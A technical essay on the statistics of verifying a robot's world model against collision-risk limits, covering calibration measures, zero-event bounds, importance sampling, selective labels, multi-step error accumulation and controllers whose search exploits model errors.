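Distance from calibration, another candidate, is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. One can estimate it from n records with an error that shrinks as 1/√n, but it isn't actionable. Rossellini and colleagues show this with an event that happens 75% of the time, and the same construction works at the robot's 1% limit. Suppose the model predicts a 0.99% chance of collision for 100 plans that always collide and a 1.01% chance for 9,900 plans that never do. Moving every prediction by 0.01 percentage points, to 1%, would make the model perfectly calibrated. Yet the verifier approves the 100 plans that collide and refuses all the safe ones. Its loss is 1.99 per plan, about twice the loss from refusing everything.

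Their own measure, cutoff calibration error, checks intervals of predictions:

cutoff error = the largest value, over all intervals I, of |average of (collision − p) × 1[p in I]|,

where 1[p in I] is 1 if the prediction p lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. In the example with 0.99% and 1.01%, it is about 1 percentage point, a hundred times the distance from calibration.

Cutoff error fits an approval threshold because the verifier approves exactly the plans with predictions from 0 to 1%. A cutoff error of zero therefore implies both conditions of decision calibration, for this limit and every other. Zero cutoff error is the same requirement as proper calibration, which Okoroafor and colleagues found while studying omniprediction.

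If the robot's cutoff error is 0.1 percentage points, no other limit would have reduced its average loss by more than 0.1 per plan. To see why, suppose the limit had been 0.6% instead of 1%. The robot would then also have refused plans whose predicted collision probability p was between 0.6% and 1%. Refusing such a plan avoids a loss of 100 if it would have collided and adds a loss of 1 either way, so the net reduction is 100 × (collision − 0.01), where collision is 1 if the plan would have collided and 0 otherwise. Since p is below 0.01, this is less than 100 × (collision − p). Averaged over all plans, the reduction is therefore at most 100 times the cutoff error. The same argument works for a looser limit.

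Rossellini and colleagues prove a general version for losses between 0 and 1. No monotone (order-preserving) correction of the predictions can reduce the loss by more than twice the cutoff error. They consider the restriction to monotone corrections fair because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

Their bound limits the estimation error to about 22/√n with 95% confidence, where n is the number of records, so a precision of 1 percentage point takes roughly 5 million records. The constant 22 is probably larger than necessary. For one known limit, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the same precision for the approved plans with about 19,000 records.

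An engineer can repair a miscalibrated model with isotonic regression, which fits the best monotone correction to the records. The corrected model's cutoff error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. Platt scaling, a common alternative that fits an S-shaped curve, can leave a model miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

### Which corrections an auditor can allow for

Calibration decision loss, the most that any user could gain from correcting the forecasts, is as hard to estimate as expected calibration error. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the corrections to a chosen family. The number of records an audit needs then depends on the complexity of the rules formed by applying a threshold to a corrected prediction. The paper measures this complexity by the VC dimension d, the largest number of predictions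 that such rules can divide into "approve" and "refuse" in every possible way. About d/ε² records are enough to estimate the restricted loss to within ε, and any audit needs at least on the order of √d records.

A single cut-off has a VC dimension of 1, so checking monotone corrections takes little data. Rules that pick out up to r separate intervals have a VC dimension of 2r, so allowing three intervals takes about six times as much data as a single cut-off. Smooth corrections have an infinite VC dimension because a smooth curve can cross the limit any number of times if each crossing is shallow enough, so no finite sample is enough to check them.

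Gopalan and colleagues also show that, for monotone corrections, the restricted loss is at least a constant times the square of the cutoff error. A large cutoff error therefore means that some user could have done better. With enough data, isotonic regression does nearly as well as the best monotone correction on every bounded proper loss, so it protects all such users at once.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, keep all corrections and change how the user responds. They prove that no testable measure can bound swap regret for every user who plays the exact best response. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, is for users who round predictions before responding. It randomly rounds each prediction to a neighbouring point on a grid of m steps, keeping the average unchanged, and then estimates the calibration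 decision loss of the rounded predictions, with m set so that this loss roughly equals the rounding error. If the result is α, a user who rounds in the same way and then best-responds has a swap regret of at most 4α, for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Whose regret it bounds | Estimation error from n records |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error, calibration decision loss | Every user's | Need not shrink |
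| Distance from calibration | Nobody's | 1/√n |
| Cutoff error | Users who consider only monotone corrections | 1/√n |
| Binned expected calibration error | Every user who rounds | 1/n^(1/3) |
| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | Every user who rounds | 1/√n, up to logarithms |

No measure that protects every user can have a faster rate than 1/√n. Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that cutoff error must be raised to a power of at most 2/3 to bound every user's swap regret, which slows its rate to 1/n^(1/3) at best. Without this change, the known bound on swap regret grows with the number of actions. That growth matters for a planner with 1,000 routes but hardly for a verifier that only approves or refuses.

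The rounding is a problem for a verifier with a low limit. If α is 0.02, the grid has 64 steps of about 1.56 percentage points, which is larger than the limit. A plan with a predicted risk of 0.5% becomes either 0% or 1.56%, so the verifier refuses it about a third of the time. A plan at 1.2%, which it should refuse, becomes 0% about a quarter of the time.

### Three million runs without a collision

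The most direct check ignores the predictions and counts collisions among approved plans. Let p be the true collision rate of these plans. If the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the resulting numbers of clean trials as 29 for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At ten minutes per approved run, one robot could therefore check its 1% limit in about 50 hours. A limit of one in a million takes about three million approved runs, which would take one robot 57 years.

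Three million runs are enough only if none ends in a collision. A single collision raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. A robot whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing three million runs without a collision, so it would usually fail the test even though it meets the specification. If the limit applies separately to ten kinds of plan, and all ten bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, each kind needs about 5.3 million collision-free runs.

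The same arithmetic limits safety tests of AI models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the zero-event bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and applies it to a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. If none of the prompts gets a harmful answer, that is strong evidence against a 1% rate of harmful answers. But it is only weak evidence for a rate of 0.05% over 0.1%, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77.

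All these bounds assume that the tested runs resemble future ones. They also apply only to the current verifier. If engineers retrain the world model, the verifier may approve different plans, and the old runs no longer directly support the bounds.

### Relative error and additive error

To estimate a collision probability, rather than show that it is below a limit, one needs to see some collisions. The observed rate in n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about √(p/n) when p is small. Dividing by p gives the relative error r:

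r ≈ 1/√(np), so n ≈ 1/(p r²).

Here np is the expected number of collisions, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 collisions. That takes 20,000 runs if the collision rate is 0.5%, and 100 million runs if it is one in a million.

The calibration measures above instead allow an additive error ε, which is meaningless when it is larger than the risk limit. Suppose a model predicts a 0% chance of collision for every plan, and 0.59% of plans collide, as in the mix of clear and crowded floors. Its cutoff error is 0.59 percentage points, so it passes an audit with a tolerance of 1 point, and the verifier approves every plan. With a risk limit of one in a million and a tolerance of 0.1 points, the same model can pass even if the true collision rate is nearly a thousand times the limit.

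The tolerance ε therefore has to be a fraction of the limit. For a limit of one in a million and a relative error of 10%, ε is 10^-7, and the general rate of 1/ε² would suggest 10^14 runs. The 100 million runs given above are enough because the outcomes of a rare event vary so little, but only with a method that uses this low variance. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares confidence intervals for statistical model checking, which estimates a system's properties from repeated runs. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual choice, gives an interval of the same width whatever the observed frequency. After three million runs without a violation, its one-sided upper bound is about 0.07%, or 700 times the limit. For probabilities near 0 or 1, the paper recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial calculation behind the 3/n rule.

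Calibrating only the collision probability still takes a lot of data because collisions are rare. The factor 1/p stays the same whatever else the model predicts. Leaving out other predictions, such as travel times, saves the data needed to check them, but many of them concern common outcomes and would each need little data.

A more detailed model can even reduce the number of trials needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a collision requires a worker to step back, a sensor to miss the worker and a brake to fail, each with probability 1%. If the three are independent, the collision probability is one in a million, and 10,000 trials of each would be enough to estimate it to within about 17%. But independence is a strong assumption. *R-BED* does not assume it without evidence and instead uses a bound that holds under any dependence. This bound only limits the probability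 that all three happen to that of the least likely one, which is still 1% here.

### Making collisions common in tests

Engineers can also concentrate their tests where failures are likely. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) prove what they can about a program, then sample the remaining inputs. In their example, a solver proves that a safety monitor works correctly on 99.43% of its expected inputs, and their tool draws all its samples from the other 0.57%. If a similar proof ruled out collisions in all but 0.57% of the robot's runs, about 17,000 collision-free runs from that 0.57% would replace the three million. But the proof would hold only if its model of the warehouse were right.

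Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event happens, and it needs no proof. The engineer tests under conditions that make the event more common, then weights each run by its probability in normal operation divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a worker steps back in one run in 10,000, and 1% of those runs end in a collision. The engineer does 20,000 test runs and has a worker or a dummy step back in half of them. About 100 of these runs end in a collision, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million runs, with a relative error of about 10%. Getting the same precision from ordinary runs would take about 100 million of them.

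The weights depend on a model of normal operation. If the model assumes that workers step back once in 10,000 runs but they really do so once in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more of these tests won't reveal the error.

A missing hazard causes a different error. Suppose forklifts also cause a collision in one of every 100,000 runs in which nobody steps back, so the true total is about 11 in a million. The test has 10,000 such runs, each with a weight of about 2. About nine times in ten, none of them ends in a forklift collision, and the estimate stays near one in a million. Otherwise, a single forklift collision adds 2/20,000 and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimator collapse even though the test produces more failures.

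*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) mixes normal cases into the test distribution to keep the weights bounded. This prevents the worst of the problem, but an estimate can be unreliable even with bounded weights, as in the forklift example, where they never exceed about 2. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives finite-sample bounds for weighted estimates, which would show their uncertainty more accurately. Neither method corrects a wrong figure for how often workers step back.

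Engineers often use a model to choose the tests too. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes using an approximate model that takes little compute to locate the likely failures, then sampling there. If the approximate model is the world model under audit, the tests will rarely include a hazard that it omits. And if all the runs take place inside the world model, the result is only a more precise calculation of what the model already predicts.

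### Plans that the robot never runs

A refused plan is never carried out, so it has no outcome to check. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A standard example is bail, where courts see whether people reoffend only if judges release them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never occur. Any collision that a refused plan would have caused is of the second kind.

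The engineer can bound violations with the 3/n rule using only the plans that the robot carries out, because the specification limits collisions among those plans and each has a recorded outcome. The engineer can also check whether predicted and observed collisions match among approved plans, which is half of decision calibration.

The other half is impossible to check from these records. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, the verifier refuses 2,000 with a predicted risk of 5%. The records from the other 8,000 would be the same even if all 2,000 refused plans were perfectly safe. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes error rates in this situation as partially identified, meaning that the data can only narrow them to a range.

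The gap also matters when the limit changes. If the limit falls from 1% to 0.5%, the plans that the verifier would still approve already have recorded outcomes, so the old records are enough to audit the new rule. If it rises to 2%, plans between 1% and 2% have no recorded outcomes. Engineers also should not tune the limit on approved plans alone, since the simplest way to reduce collisions among them is to approve almost nothing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the loss measured on accepted cases is lowest at an extreme setting of the decision rule.

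Random checks can reveal how often unreviewed decisions are wrong. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, study a system that sends doubtful AI decisions to an expert and spot-checks the others with a small probability γ. Weighting each error found in a spot check by 1/γ makes the estimated number of errors correct on average. Their basic method keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a target, but its bound on the difference is at least 1/γ divided by the expected number of errors. If γ is 1% and 100 errors are expected, the bound is at least 1, which guarantees nothing because a share is never more than 1.

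Their expert can tell whether a decision is wrong by reading it, but someone has to run a refused plan to learn whether it would have ended in a collision, perhaps with dummies in place of people. Running a random 1% of the 2,000 refused plans means 20 runs and, if the model is right, about one collision. The engineer would also learn little from so few runs, since plans with a 5% risk get through 20 runs without a collision 36% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the refused plans are below the 1% limit, and so were refused needlessly on average, the engineer would need to run 299 plans that the model predicts are dangerous without a collision.

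## Proofs for specifications over several steps or events

A specification may forbid both collisions and dropped packages, or a collision at any step of a long run. Each of these violations combines simpler events, and a model can be calibrated on every simpler event but still be wrong about the combination.

### Two events of 1% each

Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of a collision and a 1% chance of a dropped package. If the package falls in every collision and never otherwise, the chance that at least one happens is 1%. If the two never happen in the same run, it is 2%. Calibrating the model on each event separately doesn't determine where in this range the chance lies, so a verifier can't establish whether the plan meets a 1.5% limit on the compound event.

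A cautious verifier could add the two predictions. If both are exactly right for a plan, the sum is never too low. But calibrated predictions are only right on average, and their sum can be too low among the plans that the verifier approves.

| Predicted collision | Predicted drop | Plans | Collisions observed | Drops observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 1,000 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.4% | 2% | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |
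| 2% | 0.4% | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |

The collision and drop predictions are both perfectly calibrated. For example, of 2,000 plans with a predicted collision probability of 0.4%, 8 end in collisions. With a limit of 1% on the sum of the two predictions, the verifier approves only the first 1,000 plans, which each have a sum of 0.8%. If the collisions and drops happen in different runs, 1.6% of the approved plans violate the specification.

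The engineer therefore has to test "collision or drop" as its own event among the approved plans. This adds little work, because the verifier needs only the combinations that the specification names, and a few more tests need little more data.

### The probability of a violation within H steps

A collision at any of 100 steps is a compound event too. If each step has a 0.01% chance of a collision, the chance for the run could be anything from 0.01% to 1%. Many world models predict only one step at a time, so the verifier has to combine these predictions.

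The usual way is to describe the situation at each step by a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. Let P(s′|s) be the probability that the next state is s′ when the robot follows the policy in state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The probability q_h(s) of reaching U by step H, starting from state s at step h, follows from a backward recursion:

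q_H(s) = 1 if s is in U, and 0 otherwise,

q_h(s) = 1 if s is in U, and otherwise the sum over s′ of P(s′|s) × q_{h+1}(s′).

Suppose a robot on a clear floor has a 10% chance of being near a worker at the next step. When it is near a worker, it has a 2% chance of a collision and otherwise returns to a clear floor.

| Steps left | Risk from a clear floor | Risk with a worker nearby |
|---|---|---|
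| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 2.196% |

The 0.38% is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2%.

Some specifications depend on the past, such as "after an alarm, stay out of the aisle until someone resets it", so the state must include some memory of it. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) describe the standard construction in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. It translates a temporal logic formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the run's progress, and adds the automaton's state to the robot's. The specification then becomes a condition on which combined states the run visits.

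Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, do something similar for limits on an accumulated cost, such as time spent close to people. Their state includes the remaining budget, and a violation happens when it runs out. Tracking the budget makes the recursion longer to compute but adds no unknown probabilities, because the budget updates by a fixed rule. They reuse one estimate of each original transition for every budget and every step.

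### How errors add up

The verifier has to run the recursion with the model's probabilities P̂ instead of the true ones, which gives q̂ instead of q. For a state outside U, adding and subtracting the same term gives

q̂_h(s) − q_h(s) = e_h(s) + the sum over s′ of P(s′|s) × [q̂_{h+1}(s′) − q_{h+1}(s′)],

where e_h(s) = the sum over s′ of [P̂(s′|s) − P(s′|s)] × q̂_{h+1}(s′).

The term e_h(s) is the model's error at this step about the violation probability that it will predict at the next one. The rest is the original difference one step later, averaged over the real next states. Repeating the substitution until step H, where q̂ and q are equal, leaves

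q̂_0(s_0) − q_0(s_0) = the sum over steps h of the average of e_h over real runs from s_0,

with e_h set to zero once a run has reached U. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the average sizes of the per-step errors. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, use a general form of this identity, the value difference lemma.

The bound doesn't count errors that don't change the predicted risk, such as a wrong prediction about which of two equally safe aisles the robot will enter. By contrast, the (1 − ε)^n rule from Dalrymple and colleagues counts every model error.

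Suppose the model predicts a collision probability of 0.0001 at each of 100 steps, and the true probability is 0.0002. The verifier computes a total risk of 1 − 0.9999^100 = 0.995% and approves the plan because this is below the robot's 1% limit. The true risk is 1 − 0.9998^100 = 1.98%. The errors of 0.0001 per step are all in the same direction, so over the run they add up to almost 1 percentage point, which is nearly as large as the limit itself.

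If the true probability instead alternates between 0 and 0.0002, every step's error is just as large, but the true risk for the run is about 0.995%, as predicted. A tolerance on the size of each error can't distinguish these cases. To keep the total error below 0.1 percentage points whatever the signs of the per-step errors, the engineer would need to keep each one below 0.00001.

### Calibrated at every step and wrong about the run

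Errors with opposite signs cancel, so it seems natural to require only that they average to zero. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) defines a condition of this kind for any predicted long-run value, including a violation probability. For the robot, it requires that among all states with a predicted risk of v, the average predicted risk at the real next state is also v. An engineer can check this with records of single steps, even if no run is complete.

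They also give a method that corrects the predicted values directly, without changing the model's dynamics. It fits a curve from old predictions to new ones, using records that may come from another policy. The statistical guarantees don't require the original predictor to be able to represent the true values.

Van der Laan and Kallus call the condition a minimal requirement, "not a guarantee of value accuracy". An example shows how much it can miss. A robot takes two routes equally often, and on either route the predicted risk rises to 2% if the robot meets a worker and falls to zero if it doesn't.

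| Route | Predicted risk at the start | Runs that meet a worker | Collision rate after meeting one | True risk of the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blind corner) | 0.5% | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| B (open junction) | 1.5% | 75% | 1% | 0.75% |

The model passes every step's test. On route A, the average prediction after the first stage is 0.25 × 2% = 0.5%, and on route B it is 1.5%. Among all runs with a 2% prediction, a quarter are on route A and three quarters are on route B, so the collision rate is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. Yet a verifier with a 1% limit wrongly approves route A and wrongly refuses route B.

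The step tests miss this because they mix approved and refused plans. If the engineer applies them only to approved runs, the later test shows a 5% collision rate where the model predicts 2%. Adding up the differences over all steps of a run leaves only the prediction at the start and the outcome at the end. The verifier therefore still needs the check from the single-event case, that predicted and observed violations match among approved plans.

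Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound that separates the two sources of error. The typical error in the predicted value is at most

√C/(1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error).

The refinement error is the error that remains after the best possible correction that uses only the predictions and no other information about the state. In the example, someone who sees only "2%" can't tell the two routes apart. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, which is comparable to adding up errors over 100 steps. C measures how far runs drift from the states in the data, and it is 1 if the data has the policy's long-run mix of states.

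### Models that only need to get the recursion right

Requiring the model to reproduce the recursion at every state is stricter than requiring it to match averages, but still much weaker than requiring a correct model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea. Given a policy and any function v that assigns a number to each state, one update replaces v(s) with the expected reward in s plus the discounted average of v at the next state. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if it gives the same update as the real world for every pair of a policy and a function.

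For the verifier, the set contains one policy and the functions q_1 to q_H. A model that gets these updates right computes the correct violation probability from every state, whatever else it gets wrong. (Their setting has discounted rewards without a final step, but the backward recursion gives the same result for H steps.)

Requirements that cover more policies and functions can fix more of the model. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a table of transition probabilities has 10 million entries. Each pair of a policy and a function adds at most one equation per state, so one policy and 100 functions add at most 100,000 equations, or 1% of the number of entries. Ten policies that together cover every action in every state, combined with 1,000 independent functions, determine the whole table.

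A model that is right for some functions is automatically right for all their weighted sums. This doesn't rescue the verifier that predicts collisions and drops separately, because the risk of either one is

q(collision) + q(drop) − q(both),

and the last function isn't a weighted sum of the others. It has to be in the set as well.

Ordinary training may miss an equivalent model even when one is available. Grimm and colleagues prove this for maximum likelihood, which chooses the model under which the recorded transitions are most probable. If a model is too small to represent everything, maximum-likelihood training favours accuracy on common traffic over accuracy on the rare moment when a worker steps back.

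In a follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require only that the model give the correct long-run value of each policy in a chosen set. They prove that checking each policy's update on its own value function is enough. Even if the set includes every policy, many models can qualify, because a model may assign any behaviour to a feature that never affects the values, such as the colour of the boxes. The best policy in any of these models is also best in the real world.

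Grimm and colleagues show that this guarantee for planning holds if the model is right about every deterministic policy, but can fail if even one is left out. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10^1000 such policies. A verifier that receives a finished policy needs the model to be right only about that policy. Policies selected by a search raise further problems.

Nobody knows the true functions q in advance. The error identity doesn't require them, because it tests the model on its own predictions q̂. If e_h is zero at every state that real runs reach, then q̂ is exactly right for those runs.

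### Does calibrating the dynamics give correct values?

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state a theorem that the value of a policy under the true dynamics equals its value under any calibrated dynamics. This seems to make separate proofs for multi-step specifications unnecessary. If "value" meant the probability of a collision within 100 steps, a verifier could calibrate the one-step model and trust the collision probability computed from it.

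The theorem requires only classwise calibration, with each possible next state as a class. This calibration must hold over the stationary distribution of the policy under evaluation, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state in the long run. Records from an older policy generally have a different distribution of states.

"Value" is also an average over that stationary distribution, not the value from a given starting state. The published proof uses the model for one step and the true value function after that, but it can be extended to use the model at every step. Classwise calibration means that the model predicts every next state with the right overall frequency, so if the robot starts with the long-run mix of states, it keeps that mix under the model too. The average reward at each step is therefore the same in the model as in reality.

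The theorem is therefore correct but gives little information about risk. A model that ignores the current state and always predicts the long-run mix is perfectly calibrated. If the robot collides about once in 100,000 steps and then stays stuck for about 100, it spends about 0.1% of its time in a collision state. The model then predicts a 0.1% chance of a collision at every step, or 9.5% over 100 steps, while the true risk over 100 steps from a clear floor is about 0.1%. The model predicts the same risk from a crowded floor, where the true risk may be far higher. A verifier that needs the H-step risk of a specific plan has to calibrate that number or control the per-step errors along the runs that the plan produces.

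### The price of serving every specification

The verifier's event can also be written as a reward, which connects it to a large literature on how much exploration a robot needs. If the reward is 1 when the run first enters an unsafe state and 0 at all other times, the expected total reward equals the probability of a violation. To make a planner avoid violations, we can instead give a reward of 1 at step H if the run has stayed safe.

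Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many runs a robot needs if it is given the reward only after data collection ends. The data must then yield a nearly optimal policy for any reward. With S states, A actions, H steps and a tolerance ε, they proved that this takes at least about S²AH²/ε² runs, which is S times the SAH²/ε² needed for one reward known in advance.

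The factor comes from how much of each transition distribution one has to learn. After n samples, the estimated average of one fixed function over the next state has an error of about 1/√n, however many states there are. Estimating the probabilities of all S next states has a total error of about √(S/n), and an unlucky choice of reward can make all of these errors add up instead of cancelling, much as a pattern of signs does for the misses in the expected calibration error. Adding functions to a known list increases the number of samples needed only logarithmically with the length of the list.

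Ridel and Cohen sharpened these results for dynamics that can differ from step to step, which adds another factor of H. Serving every reward takes at least on the order of S²AH³/ε² runs, matching an earlier algorithm up to logarithms. "Reward-agnostic" exploration, in which the reward comes from a list of polynomial size, takes about

SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε

runs with their algorithm. The first term dominates for small enough ε, and there the saving is the full factor S. The next table sets S to 1,000, A to 10 and H to 100, with all constants equal to 1.

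| Tolerance ε | Listed rewards, first term only | Listed rewards, both terms | Every reward | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^14 | 10^17 | 10^17 | None |
| 0.001 | 10^16 | 10^18 | 10^19 | 10 times |
| 0.00001 | 10^20 | 2 × 10^20 | 10^23 | 500 times |

The saving comes close to S only when ε is below about 1/(SH), which is far stricter than most users need. However, the second term is specific to this algorithm, and no lower bound shows that it is necessary.

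The totals are also too pessimistic for a violation probability, because the bounds allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, or 100 per run, while a safety specification has a total reward of at most 1. Ridel and Cohen cite a bound by Zhang and colleagues for that case. On the probability scale, it is about S²A/ε² runs if the dynamics stay the same at each step. With ε at 0.01, this is 10^11 runs to cover every such reward, instead of 10^17.

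The factor S can also disappear when each state and action has only a few possible next states. A robot, for example, can usually reach only a few neighbouring positions in one step. Lu and Yi assume that each state and action has at most d₀ possible next states, where d₀ is a small known number. Learning a whole transition distribution then takes about d₀ times as much data as learning one average, instead of S times as much. If d₀ is 5, choosing the specification in advance saves little data.

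The method builds a set of plausible distributions for each state and action, then runs the backward recursion with the worst distribution in each set. If every set contains the true distribution, the result is an upper bound on the violation probability of every policy considered, including one that a planner selects after seeing the data.

To find a safe and nearly optimal policy, they need about

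SA × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

sampled transitions, and they prove that no method can do better except for logarithmic factors and constants. Here ε is the tolerance on the reward and ρ is a safety margin. The method competes with policies whose violation probability is at least ρ below the limit. With the same S and A, γ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the safety term alone is about 10^12 transitions.

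### Estimating one property or the whole model

A verifier checking one finished policy can count violations over complete runs, so it doesn't need to explore. Perez and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough to estimate to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a run meets its specification. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is about 18,000 runs, regardless of the number of states.

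Their algorithm for finding a policy instead learns each transition probability to within ε/(ST), where T is the length of a run. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, the tolerance is 10^-7, and Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2 × 10^14 samples of each state and action. The tolerance is much stricter than necessary because it is set for the case where all the errors push in the same direction. But the learned model also covers other policies, while the 18,000 runs support conclusions only about the policy that produced them.

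They also explain why the specification should have a time limit. Suppose it requires that the robot never collide, over an unlimited number of steps. A policy that has a one-in-a-billion chance of colliding at each step will eventually violate this, unlike a policy that has no chance of colliding. No number of samples fixed in advance can distinguish such policies in general, because the collision probability could always be smaller. Perez and colleagues therefore need an extra quantity, the time that runs take to settle into their long-term behaviour. With a limit of 100 steps, the two policies are practically the same.

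A middle option between watching whole runs and learning every transition is for a verifier to learn only the transitions that affect the property. Meggendorfer and colleagues study this in statistical model checking, where they distinguish estimating all the transition probabilities from estimating one property, such as the probability of a crash. The algorithms they compare against estimate every transition even when the user wants only one property, and divide the allowed chance of error among all the transitions, so each irrelevant transition widens the confidence intervals for the rest.

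The structure of the system shows which estimates the verifier can skip. If a state is certain to lead to a violation, or can never lead to one, its exact transition probabilities don't matter. If a robot moves around inside a loading bay before leaving by one of two exits, the verifier may need only the probability that it leaves by each exit, not the probability of every movement inside.

Meggendorfer and colleagues found that, on standard benchmark systems, better confidence intervals and other improvements that apply to any property reduced the worst-case number of samples by a factor of 1.2 to 3.1. Counting only the transitions relevant to a given property raised the factor to between 1.6 and 1,579, with an average of 91.

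They then compared the methods on sampled data for nine properties, and needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples for the same precision. For the probability of a crash in a model of the game Pac-Man, they needed 99 samples instead of 1,560. These savings come from both the better intervals and the use of structure, so they don't isolate the value of knowing the property. The precision was also coarse, between 0.04 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a verifier with a 1% limit would need far more samples with either method.

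Skipping transitions requires knowing which ones are possible. The benchmarks assume this knowledge, and without it the method needs a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If the engineer's warehouse map leaves out the forklifts on the shortcut, the analysis can classify the shortcut as a place from which no collision is possible, and the verifier will then take no samples there.

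## Proofs and limits for controllers that search the model

A verifier judges the plans it is given, while a controller that searches the world model finds its own plans and so chooses which of the model's predictions to act on. The controller's actions also change the outcomes, so records from one controller may not describe another controller's runs.

### A calibrated group with a few dangerous plans

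Suppose the model predicts a 0.5% chance of collision for a large group of plans. For 99.9% of them, the true probability is 0.45%. The other 0.1% take a shortcut behind a shelf, where the model has no record of forklifts, and their true probability is 50%. The collision rate over the whole group is

0.999 × 0.45% + 0.001 × 50% ≈ 0.5%,

so the group is calibrated. A verifier that receives plans at random from this group can approve them all and stay well within its 1% limit.

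The shortcut is also the fastest way across the floor, so a controller that draws several plans from the group and runs the fastest one will take the shortcut whenever at least one of those plans uses it.

| Plans compared | Chance of taking the shortcut | Predicted collision probability | True collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
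| 1,000 | 63% | 0.5% | 32% |

Calibration averages over the plans in the calibration data, but the search produces a different mix of plans. Decision calibration on the same data fails too, because it averages over every plan with an acceptable prediction, including the many that the controller never runs. A test on the plans it runs would reveal the error quickly, since about 32 of every 100 runs would end in a collision when the controller has 1,000 plans to compare.

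In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) warn that a learning agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot arm whose planner did this. When the gripper missed a cube, the model still predicted that the cube would "magically" attach to the arm, and better search couldn't fix this error.

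Random errors cause a related bias, the optimizer's curse, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler (2006). Suppose 100 plans all have a true collision probability of 1.2%, and the model's estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest of 100 normally distributed values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the controller picks the plan that looks safest, its predicted risk is therefore about 0.45%, although no single estimate was biased. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected error of the selected estimate as

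(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal values. Here h² is 0, σ is 0.3 and κ is 2.5.

Calibration does remove this second bias, because a calibrated model would predict 1.2% for all 100 plans. More generally, if the plans are independent draws from the calibration distribution and the controller chooses using only their predicted risks, the chosen plan's predicted risk is still right on average. The shortcut is a problem because the controller selects on speed, which is related to the model's errors.

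### Bounds that hold for every policy at once

Let r(π) be the true violation probability of a policy π and r̂(π) its estimate. For a policy chosen before anyone looks at the data, it is enough that

P(|r̂(π) − r(π)| > ε) ≤ δ.

A controller compares estimates before it chooses, so it needs the stronger statement

P(|r̂(π) − r(π)| > ε for at least one π that the search could return) ≤ δ.

If this uniform bound holds, the estimate for the selected policy is within ε of the truth however the controller searched.

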